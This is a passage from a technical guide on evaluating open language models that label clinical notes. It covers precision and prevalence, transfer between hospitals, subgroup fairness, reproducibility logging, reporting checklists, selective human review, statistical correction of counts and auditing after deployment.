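| True cases found | 0.90 × 500 = 450 | 0.90 × 20 = 18 |
| Notes without the condition | 500 | 980 |
| False alarms | 0.05 × 500 = 25 | 0.05 × 980 = 49 |
| Precision | 450 / 475 = 95% | 18 / 67 = 27% |

The model is the same in both columns, but in the second almost three of every four flagged patients don't have the condition. Precision can also differ between two hospitals if the condition is more common at one of them. In Mukherjee and colleagues' reference labels, 26.5% of the Boston notes recorded anaemia from blood loss, compared with 0.6% of the NIH notes. This model would have a precision of about 87% in Boston and 10% at the NIH.

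Choosing a model by recall alone can lead a team to pick a small model that flags too much. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, ran open models on the notes of adults admitted to a hospital in Calgary and compared the results with a chart review of 10,659 patients. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters had an average sensitivity (recall) of 0.97 but a precision of 0.4. In the tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter version had a recall of 89.5% and a precision of 20.1%, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had a recall of 75.6% and a precision of 69.7%.

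Teams often add known positive notes to a test set, because a random sample would contain too few. This is a reasonable way to measure sensitivity, but precision on the enriched set will be too high. The team should instead measure specificity on randomly chosen negative notes, then calculate precision from sensitivity, specificity and the real prevalence. This takes many negative notes, because small errors in specificity can change precision a lot when prevalence is low. If a model is right on 99 of 100 negative notes, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a prevalence of 2%, its precision could then be anywhere from about 25% to 91%.

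### Other hospitals

Good results on public notes may not carry over to the documents that a hospital or insurer handles. Krishnamoorthy, Singh and Tafreshi (2024), in *LLM-Based Section Identifiers Excel on Open Source but Stumble in Real World*, asked GPT-4 and two small open models to list the section headings in each document. GPT-4 nearly solved the task on public hospital notes but struggled with 100 documents that doctors sent to an insurer to get treatment approved. Many of these were faxes converted to text by software, with spelling errors, broken tables and handwriting. The 100 documents averaged 7,841 tokens, compared with 2,307 for the public MIMIC notes.

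The reference labels were also weaker. The annotators' headings fell into 464 categories, of which 394 occurred only once. When a second person annotated 24 of the documents, the Jaccard index for agreement was 0.40, though the paper also calls this figure a distance, which would make the index 0.60. Some of the drop in GPT-4's score may so reflect disagreement about what counts as a section. GPT-4 is an old model now, but faxed and handwritten pages are still a harder test than clean public notes.

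Newer tests suggest that models trained on one hospital's notes lose more performance when applied to another hospital's notes than models that rely on instructions. Karacan and colleagues trained BERT-type models on MIMIC notes and compared them with open chat models given only instructions and a sample of the output format. The table shows macro F1 after the team replaced any invalid labels from the chat models with the closest valid one.

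| Model | MIMIC notes | New obstetric notes |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedBERT, trained on MIMIC notes | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, instructions only | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructions only | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The chat models scored higher on the obstetric notes partly because those notes had 28 possible labels, compared with 51 for the MIMIC notes. It is fairer to compare models within the last column, where even the 8-billion-parameter model beat the trained one. The test was also easier for the trained model because the team left out section types found only in obstetrics, which the model had never seen.

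Trained language models also lose accuracy, but less. When *MedSlice* tested its Llama model on 50 breast cancer notes from a hospital in San Francisco, F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.82 for recent history and from 0.94 to 0.87 for assessment and plan. One of the original annotators labelled the new notes under the same guidelines, so the style of writing changed while the definition of where a section ends stayed the same.

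None of these tests used retrieved examples, so they don't show how well an example store built at one hospital works at another. A second hospital can test this by labelling its own notes once with the first hospital's store and once with a store of local passages. If the local store gives much more accurate labels, each site needs its own labelled examples.

### Groups of patients

A model can be accurate on average and still fail more often for some patients. Chen and colleagues tested this on 5,043 sentences from Boston discharge summaries, each containing a possibly stigmatising word such as "noncompliant". Two annotators judged whether each sentence cast the patient in a negative light, and their agreement was high (kappa above 0.9). Chen and colleagues compared recall, F1 and the false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences that a model flags) across sex, age and race. The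 trained models had larger gaps between groups than the prompted ones, which were given zero to 16 examples of each label. The examples were chosen at random, so the result does not cover dynamic prompting.

Such a test gives less precise results for smaller groups. The data contain 3,205 sentences about white patients but only 125 about Asian patients, of which 56 are harmless. Even if all 56 were in the test set and a model flagged six of them, the false positive rate of 11% would have a confidence interval of about 5% to 21%. A five-point gap between this group and another could easily be due to chance, and a real gap of that size could go unnoticed. The team can label extra notes from small groups, and it should publish the counts along with the rates.

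Prevalence also differs between groups. Annotators marked 71.5% of the sentences about Black patients as stigmatising, against 63.7% for white and 55.2% for Asian patients. A model with the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone would therefore have different precision for each group, so a gap in precision or F1 alone does not show that the model treats patients differently. Evaluators should also compare sensitivity and specificity.

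With dynamic prompting, accuracy can also be lower for a group because the store holds few passages like theirs. Notes written through an interpreter, or notes about pregnancy when the store was built from surgical wards, may retrieve only dissimilar examples. The software computes the similarity of every retrieved passage, so the team can compare the groups' average similarity before it labels any more notes, and add stored examples where the average is low.

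## What to fix, report and check when labels enter the records

A test measures the accuracy of one set-up on one set of notes. Once the labels are in a registry, people will count them, use them to select patients and publish research based on them for years, often without knowing that a model produced them. Eventually someone will ask where a particular label came from.

### Re-creating a label

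To reproduce a label, a team needs the original note, the set-up and the examples used in the prompt, not just the model's name.

| What to keep or record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model's weight files, with a hash of each | The developer may replace the files and keep the name |
| Level of quantisation and number format | The same model at 4 and at 16 bits can give different labels |
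| Serving software with its version, and the type of processor | Default settings and rounding differ |
| Temperature, seed, length limit and any constraint on the output | Nobody can tell greedy decoding from random draws |
| The whole prompt as the model received it, with its chat template | The wording survives but the token sequence does not |
| The program that turns answers into labels | The same answer becomes a different label |
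| A dated, read-only copy of the example store, and the embedding model | The search returns other examples |
| For each note, the retrieved examples in order, and the model's raw answer | Nobody can trace a wrong label to a wrong example |

A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so two hospitals can confirm that they hold the same weights by comparing 64 characters instead of many gigabytes.

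The first seven rows are the same for thousands of notes, so the team can store them once under a version number. The log for each label is then short. For the passage about the widow who stopped smoking, it might look like this:

```
note:      4417, version 2
set-up:    section-labeller 1.3
store:     2026-11-02
examples:  118, 052, 207
answer:    "social history"
label:     social history
reviewed:  no
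```

The log lists the examples by number because copying their text would put parts of other patients' notes into the patient's file. If the hospital later has to delete a patient's passage from the store, it can no longer re-create the labels that relied on it, but it can still identify them from the log.

Published studies vary in how much of their set-up they report. Xu and colleagues name the exact release of each model, the version of the serving software, greedy decoding, the 32-bit format and a limit of 8,000 output tokens, and they publish their prompts. *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* compares Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, run on one serving program, with Meditron-7B, compressed to 4 bits and run on another, so any gap between the two models could come partly from the set-ups. The Llama serving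 program ran in a container, which packages a program with the other software it needs and is a convenient way to keep everything except the hardware fixed.

Open weights make all this possible because the hospital has the files, and no vendor can withdraw or update them. The same files can still produce different labels, because rounding can change a label that was nearly tied with another. Hardware also wears out, and the Lausanne hospital used a 32-bit format to work around its old graphics cards, so a new server would probably change the arithmetic too. The simplest protection is to keep the earlier labels when a new set-up relabels old notes, and to store the new labels beside them.

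### What papers should report

Two checklists cover most medical studies of language models. TRIPOD-LLM extends TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting models that predict a patient's diagnosis or prognosis. According to *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop or evaluate language models. MI-CLAIM-GEN adapts a 2020 checklist for predictive models to generative models. It adds items on ethical standards and asks for clearer reporting of how researchers selected patients when the data are free text (Miao 2024, *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*).

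A completed form, *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies*, shows the items in use. Several bear directly on labelling with retrieved examples:

- how the reference labels came about, with the guidelines, the annotators' experience and their agreement
- the base model, embedding model and retrieval model
- separate data for training, prompt design and testing, divided by patient
- all the prompts that the team tested, and the software that the code depends on
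- the hardware, and the settings of the model
- what happens when the data change, and how to evaluate the system after launch.

The form has no item for the examples used in the prompt for each note, so a dynamic prompting study could complete the whole form and still leave its labels impossible to re-create. It also has an item for a "clinical model card", a summary of what the system is for and where it fails, but the team that filled in this form had not written one.

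Many studies fall well short of these standards. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies that compared models' cancer treatment advice with the decisions of hospital teams or with guidelines:

| What the study did | Studies out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Published its prompts, or enough detail to repeat them | 23 |
| Asked the same question more than once to test consistency | 9 |
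| Hid from the assessors whether advice came from the model | 8 |
| Separated minor disagreements from clinically important ones | 4 |
| Fully stated settings such as temperature | 3 |

The other 28 studies stated their settings only in part. The omission matters because the studies that repeated their questions got very different results. ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent for 32% of queries in a study of 362 breast cancer patients, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were always consistent in a study of head and neck cancer. Konzmann and colleagues devised the scoring scheme themselves and nobody has validated it, but checking whether a paper states its temperature takes little judgement.

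The review covers treatment advice, where the models were mostly closed, and labelling studies may be better reported. Reviews of other specialties also found poor reporting. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to its studies and found that they often left out details of the model and prompts and seldom shared code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found inadequate reporting in radiology.

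The low count for clinically important disagreements has a parallel in labelling, where some errors also matter more than others. Macro F1 counts a family history labelled as social history the same as a drug allergy wrongly labelled "absent". A paper can list the serious errors separately in a few lines.

### Which labels a person should check

A hospital can let the program label the notes with high confidence scores and send the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of notes that the program labels alone, and risk is the share of those labels that are wrong. Lower coverage should mean lower risk, but only if wrong labels tend to have lower confidence scores than correct ones.

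*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) compares three ways to score confidence with AlpaCare-7B, an open medical model: the paper's own method, M-SMC; how often the answers agree across repeated runs; and token probabilities. Each method also chooses the labels, so their overall error rates differ. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the percentage of errors a reviewer would find by checking the least confident fifth of the notes. A random fifth would contain 20% of them.

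| Method | Risk, all notes | Risk at 80% coverage | Errors in the reviewed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-SMC | 0.21 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.49 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.59 | 25% |

With the best method, 1,000 notes contain 210 errors. A reviewer who checked 200 notes would correct about 106 of the errors, and the other 104 would go into the records. Choosing notes by token probability would catch barely more errors than choosing them at random. Agreement between answers was also an erratic guide, because its risk among the more confident half of the notes varied between 0.14 and 0.49 instead of rising steadily.

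The share of notes that need no review depends on the accuracy the hospital wants. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a closed model's own probabilities could support almost no automatic decisions at 95% accuracy. With a recalibrated score that combined those probabilities with word counts, the system could decide 42% of a balanced sample automatically at 95% accuracy and 57.5% at 90%. The recalibration made the confident predictions easier to identify but did not improve the predictions themselves.

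A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports a correlation of at most 0.124 between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. Grok's stated confidence was 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini's was 9 on 84%.

Another option is to let the model decline to answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested open and closed models on medical exam questions, with and without an option to abstain, and on versions with essential details removed. Even accurate models often answered when they should have abstained. Adding the option made most models more cautious and had a much larger effect than removing the details. So a model with no way to decline will usually answer even when it lacks the information it needs.

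Larger models, step-by-step reasoning and worked examples made little difference. The examples, which were dynamic, raised accuracy modestly but barely raised abstention, so a hospital shouldn't expect a good example store to teach a model when to abstain. The rates themselves may not carry over from exam questions to clinical notes, which often have no correct option. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a July 2026 conference paper, *LLMs (almost) never abstain under medical uncertainty*, which *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites.

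For a rare label, a reviewer can instead check every positive, which takes less work and needs no confidence score. In the earlier example, a complication appears in 2% of notes and the labeller has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. In 1,000 notes it makes 51 errors, 49 of them false alarms. A reviewer who reads the 67 flagged notes removes all 49 and leaves two missed cases. If half the notes were positive, the reviewer would have to read 475 notes to remove 25 false alarms, and 50 missed cases would remain.

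All this assumes that reviewers correct the model's errors, which people do less reliably when a suggestion is already on the screen. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a system that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them, and 67 harmful recommendations ended up in the final documentation. This was treatment advice, which is harder to judge than a label, but a hospital can measure how much its own reviewers rely on the model by hiding the suggested label for a random share of notes and comparing the results with those for the other notes.

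### Counting from imperfect labels

Most registry labels end up in a count, where labelling errors don't cancel out. If 2% of notes truly record a complication, a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 6.7% of all notes (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98). It also understates changes over time. If the complication became twice as common, the flagged share would rise from 6.7% to 8.4%, an increase of only about a quarter.

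When the team knows the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 0.02. The formula is exact, but for rare conditions a small error in specificity changes the result a lot. If the specificity were 0.94, the same 6.7% would mean a true share of 0.8%, and if it were 0.96, the true share would be 3.1%. To measure a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point, the team would need about 1,800 negative notes. Specificity can also change between hospitals and over time, so last year's estimate may not fit this year's notes.

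#### Correcting with a random sample

A safer approach measures the error on the very notes that the team wants to count. The team draws a random sample of them, has experts label it, and uses the difference between the experts and the model to correct the model's total. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the estimate for a share as

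model's share on the unsampled notes + average of (expert label − model label) on the sampled notes

where each label is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose that a hospital has 10,000 notes and experts label 500 of them. The model flags 6.7% of the other 9,500. Among the 500, the experts find 10 cases and the model had flagged 34. The correction is (10 − 34) / 500, or −4.8 points, and the estimate is 1.9%.

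The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, but it isn't always better than using the experts' labels alone, which here give 10 out of 500, or 2%. The table compares the 95% margins of error of the two methods for this labeller, using the variance formula for the method.

| | Complication in 2% of notes | Symptom in 50% of notes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 expert labels alone | ±1.2 points | ±4.4 points |
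| Model's labels, corrected with the same 500 | ±2.0 points | ±2.6 points |

The model's labels improve the estimate for the common symptom. Experts would need to label about 1,400 notes to get the same precision without them. For the rare complication, the labels make the estimate worse, because the model's errors outnumber the true cases and the correction has to estimate those errors from 500 notes. Song and colleagues describe refined versions of the method that guard against this.

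The method requires a random sample of notes that the model has not learned from. If experts choose notes because they look difficult or because they have time for them, the sample will not be representative of the model's typical errors. Song and colleagues show on housing data that using the same sample for training and correction gives intervals that are too narrow. This mistake is easy to make with dynamic prompting. If the team adds the 500 notes to the example store and then relabels everything, each sampled note retrieves itself and the model copies the expert's label. The measured error and the correction then drop to almost nothing, while the labels on the other 9,500 notes are hardly more accurate than before.

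Researchers often want more than a share, for instance whether a complication is more common in older patients. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), replaces every label with a corrected value that can go into a regression:

corrected value = predicted label + (*R* / π) × (expert label − predicted label)

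*R* is 1 if an expert labelled the note and 0 if not, and π is the note's probability of being sampled. Suppose one note in 20 is sampled, including one of 20 notes that the model wrongly flagged. The 19 unsampled notes keep the value 1. The sampled one gets 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19, so the 20 values sum to 0. In the full method, the predicted label comes from a second model trained on the expert labels of other notes.

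Because the formula divides by π, notes can be sampled at different rates. A team could have experts label half of the flagged notes and 2% of the rest, which finds many more cases of a rare complication than sampling the same number of notes evenly. The team only needs to know each note's probability of being sampled, which must be above zero.

Neither method removes the experts' own mistakes, because both treat expert labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses that problem.

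### When the choice of model decides the finding

Errors in labels can also create findings or hide them. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens in social science. They took 37 labelling tasks from published datasets, such as the political leaning of party manifestos, and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, at temperature 0. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of one kind, that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. A conclusion counted as wrong when it differed from the one that human labels gave at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. These are the results for some of the open models:

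| Model | Found a difference where human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Found the opposite difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 43.8% | 9.5% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.9% | 34.4% | 5.6% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 34.5% | 5.0% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, so that true and absent differences count equally. Drawing conclusions at random would give a risk of about 62%. Larger models had lower risks, but going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the risk by only five points. Accurate labels didn't prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a set-up with an F1 of 0.96 still had a risk of 16%.

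By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could usually get the result they wanted. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this happened for 69.7%. Baumann and colleagues call the problem "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. It is harder to detect than p-hacking because the analysis itself can be sound.

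Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong although the two results are nearly the same. Errors were most common near the threshold. The tasks were also not clinical, and "denies fever" is easier to label than political ideology. In addition, 89% of the prompts had no examples. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject, and Murin's prompts also changed how often a model gave a clinical label.

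Expert labels protected best against false findings. With 100 expert labels and no model, false findings fell to about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when the researchers mixed expert labels with uncorrected model labels. Design-based supervised learning and a related correction also reduced false findings, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. The lowest overall risk, about 20%, came from 1,000 expert labels alone. This result slightly overstates the advantage of expert labels, because the researchers used at most 10,000 texts for each task, so 1,000 labels covered at least a tenth of them. A registry with 200,000 notes and a common label has more to gain from corrected model labels.

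A hospital should choose the model, prompt and example store, and record the choice, before anyone sees the results. The team can then repeat the analysis with a few alternatives, also named in advance, and publish all the results, so that readers can see if a finding holds with only one of four prompts.

### After launch

A hospital should decide separately for each label whether to put it into use. At Lausanne, Xu and colleagues tested six models on finding 12 kinds of side effect from immune-activating cancer drugs in 400 discharge letters. The best, Phi-4, had a macro F1 of 0.35, and its scores ran from 0.67 for pancreatitis to 0.09 for joint and muscle problems. A model's ability to find a stated fact in a long letter seems to be a poor guide to whether it can label the letter. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.998 when asked the colour of a purple dinosaur mentioned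 in two invented sentences hidden in discharge letters, but a macro F1 of 0.21 on the side effects.

The models also had to find names, dates and other identifying details. The best scored 0.34, compared with 0.94 for a BERT-type model trained on 3,010 of the hospital's own documents. Part of the gap may come from the output format, because five of the six models scored exactly zero on names, which small models can normally recognise. Every test was zero-shot, so the results don't show whether retrieved examples would help. The results are a good reason to test models before launch, but they are only weak evidence for ruling out small models.

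One way to find errors once a system is running is to rely on its users to report them. Saint-Luc, the university hospital of the Université catholique de Louvain in Brussels, tried this with a much larger open model. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the hospital's record system that finds information, summarises notes and drafts text. It runs Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters on the hospital's own server, which cost $400,000 and also serves other projects. Users can rate any answer and give a reason.

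During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 5.8% of the assistant's answers. The hospital then opened the assistant to all physicians, nurses and students. In five months 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and they rated fewer than 1% of the answers, 90 favourably and 100 unfavourably. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen, and they propose random checks of conversations and automatic detection of unsafe answers. Labels would probably get even less feedback, since a clinician may never see the registry field that the program filled in.

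Random audits don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Each month, the team draws notes at random from everything that the program has labelled, including the confident labels, and an expert labels them without seeing the program's answer. A small audit can detect only a large failure. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% certainty, a team would have to compare two samples of about 680 notes each. A team that can label 50 notes a month should therefore pool several months, and also watch signs that cost nothing:

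- the share of notes that get each label
- the share of invalid answers
- the average similarity of the retrieved examples
- how often reviewers change a label.

A sudden change in any of these is a reason to label more notes by hand, although none of them measures accuracy. For instance, a fall in similarity may mean that a department has adopted a new template that the store doesn't cover.

Existing registry data are a poor substitute for expert review in an audit. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model's values differed from the routine data in 8.6% of test cases, and a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data were wrong.

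The team also needs to tell a change in the notes from a change in the program. It can keep a fixed set of a few hundred old notes and relabel them at regular intervals, using a frozen copy of the store. If those labels change, something in the set-up has changed, perhaps through an unannounced software update. If they stay the same but the share of new notes given each label changes, the patients or the way staff write have changed. Seasons alone can cause this, since winter chest infections raise the share of notes with a cough.

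Any deliberate change needs a new test before it goes live. Saint-Luc first tries a new model on exam questions and its own standard tasks, then gives it to a group of experienced users for a fixed period and releases or rejects it based on their judgement. Changing a labeller's prompt, model, quantisation or embedding model requires a new accuracy test on expert labels. When new passages are added to the example store, it may be enough to relabel the fixed set with the old and new stores and have an expert judge the labels that differ. The program's own labels should never go into the store without an expert's check, since the model would then repeat its mistakes when labelling later notes.

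### Which rules apply

Which rules apply depends mainly on what the labels are for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring a patient. It usually doesn't cover a program that only counts complications for a yearly report, but it may well cover one that alerts a doctor to a patient's kidney injury. A hospital that starts using registry labels for alerts should therefore check again whether the regulation applies.

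Saint-Luc treated its assistant as a class IIa medical device, the lower of the two medium-risk classes. Griot and colleagues report that the hospital notified the Belgian medicines agency under Article 5(5) of the EU's medical device regulation, which lets a hospital build and use its own device if it meets requirements for safety, performance and quality management. The hospital also completed a data protection impact assessment, because EU privacy law applies to patient data even when the data stay in the hospital. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, is phasing in further duties for high-risk systems. The hospital prepared for these with technical documentation, version control, user training and monitoring after launch. A team that keeps the logs and audits described above would already have done much of this work.

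Research use can fall under different law. The Lausanne hospital's legal unit decided that the Swiss law on human research did not cover the tests by Xu and colleagues, so the tests needed no ethics approval. The team still used only data from patients who had consented. In the United States, the main sources of rules are the health-privacy law and guidance from the Food and Drug Administration.
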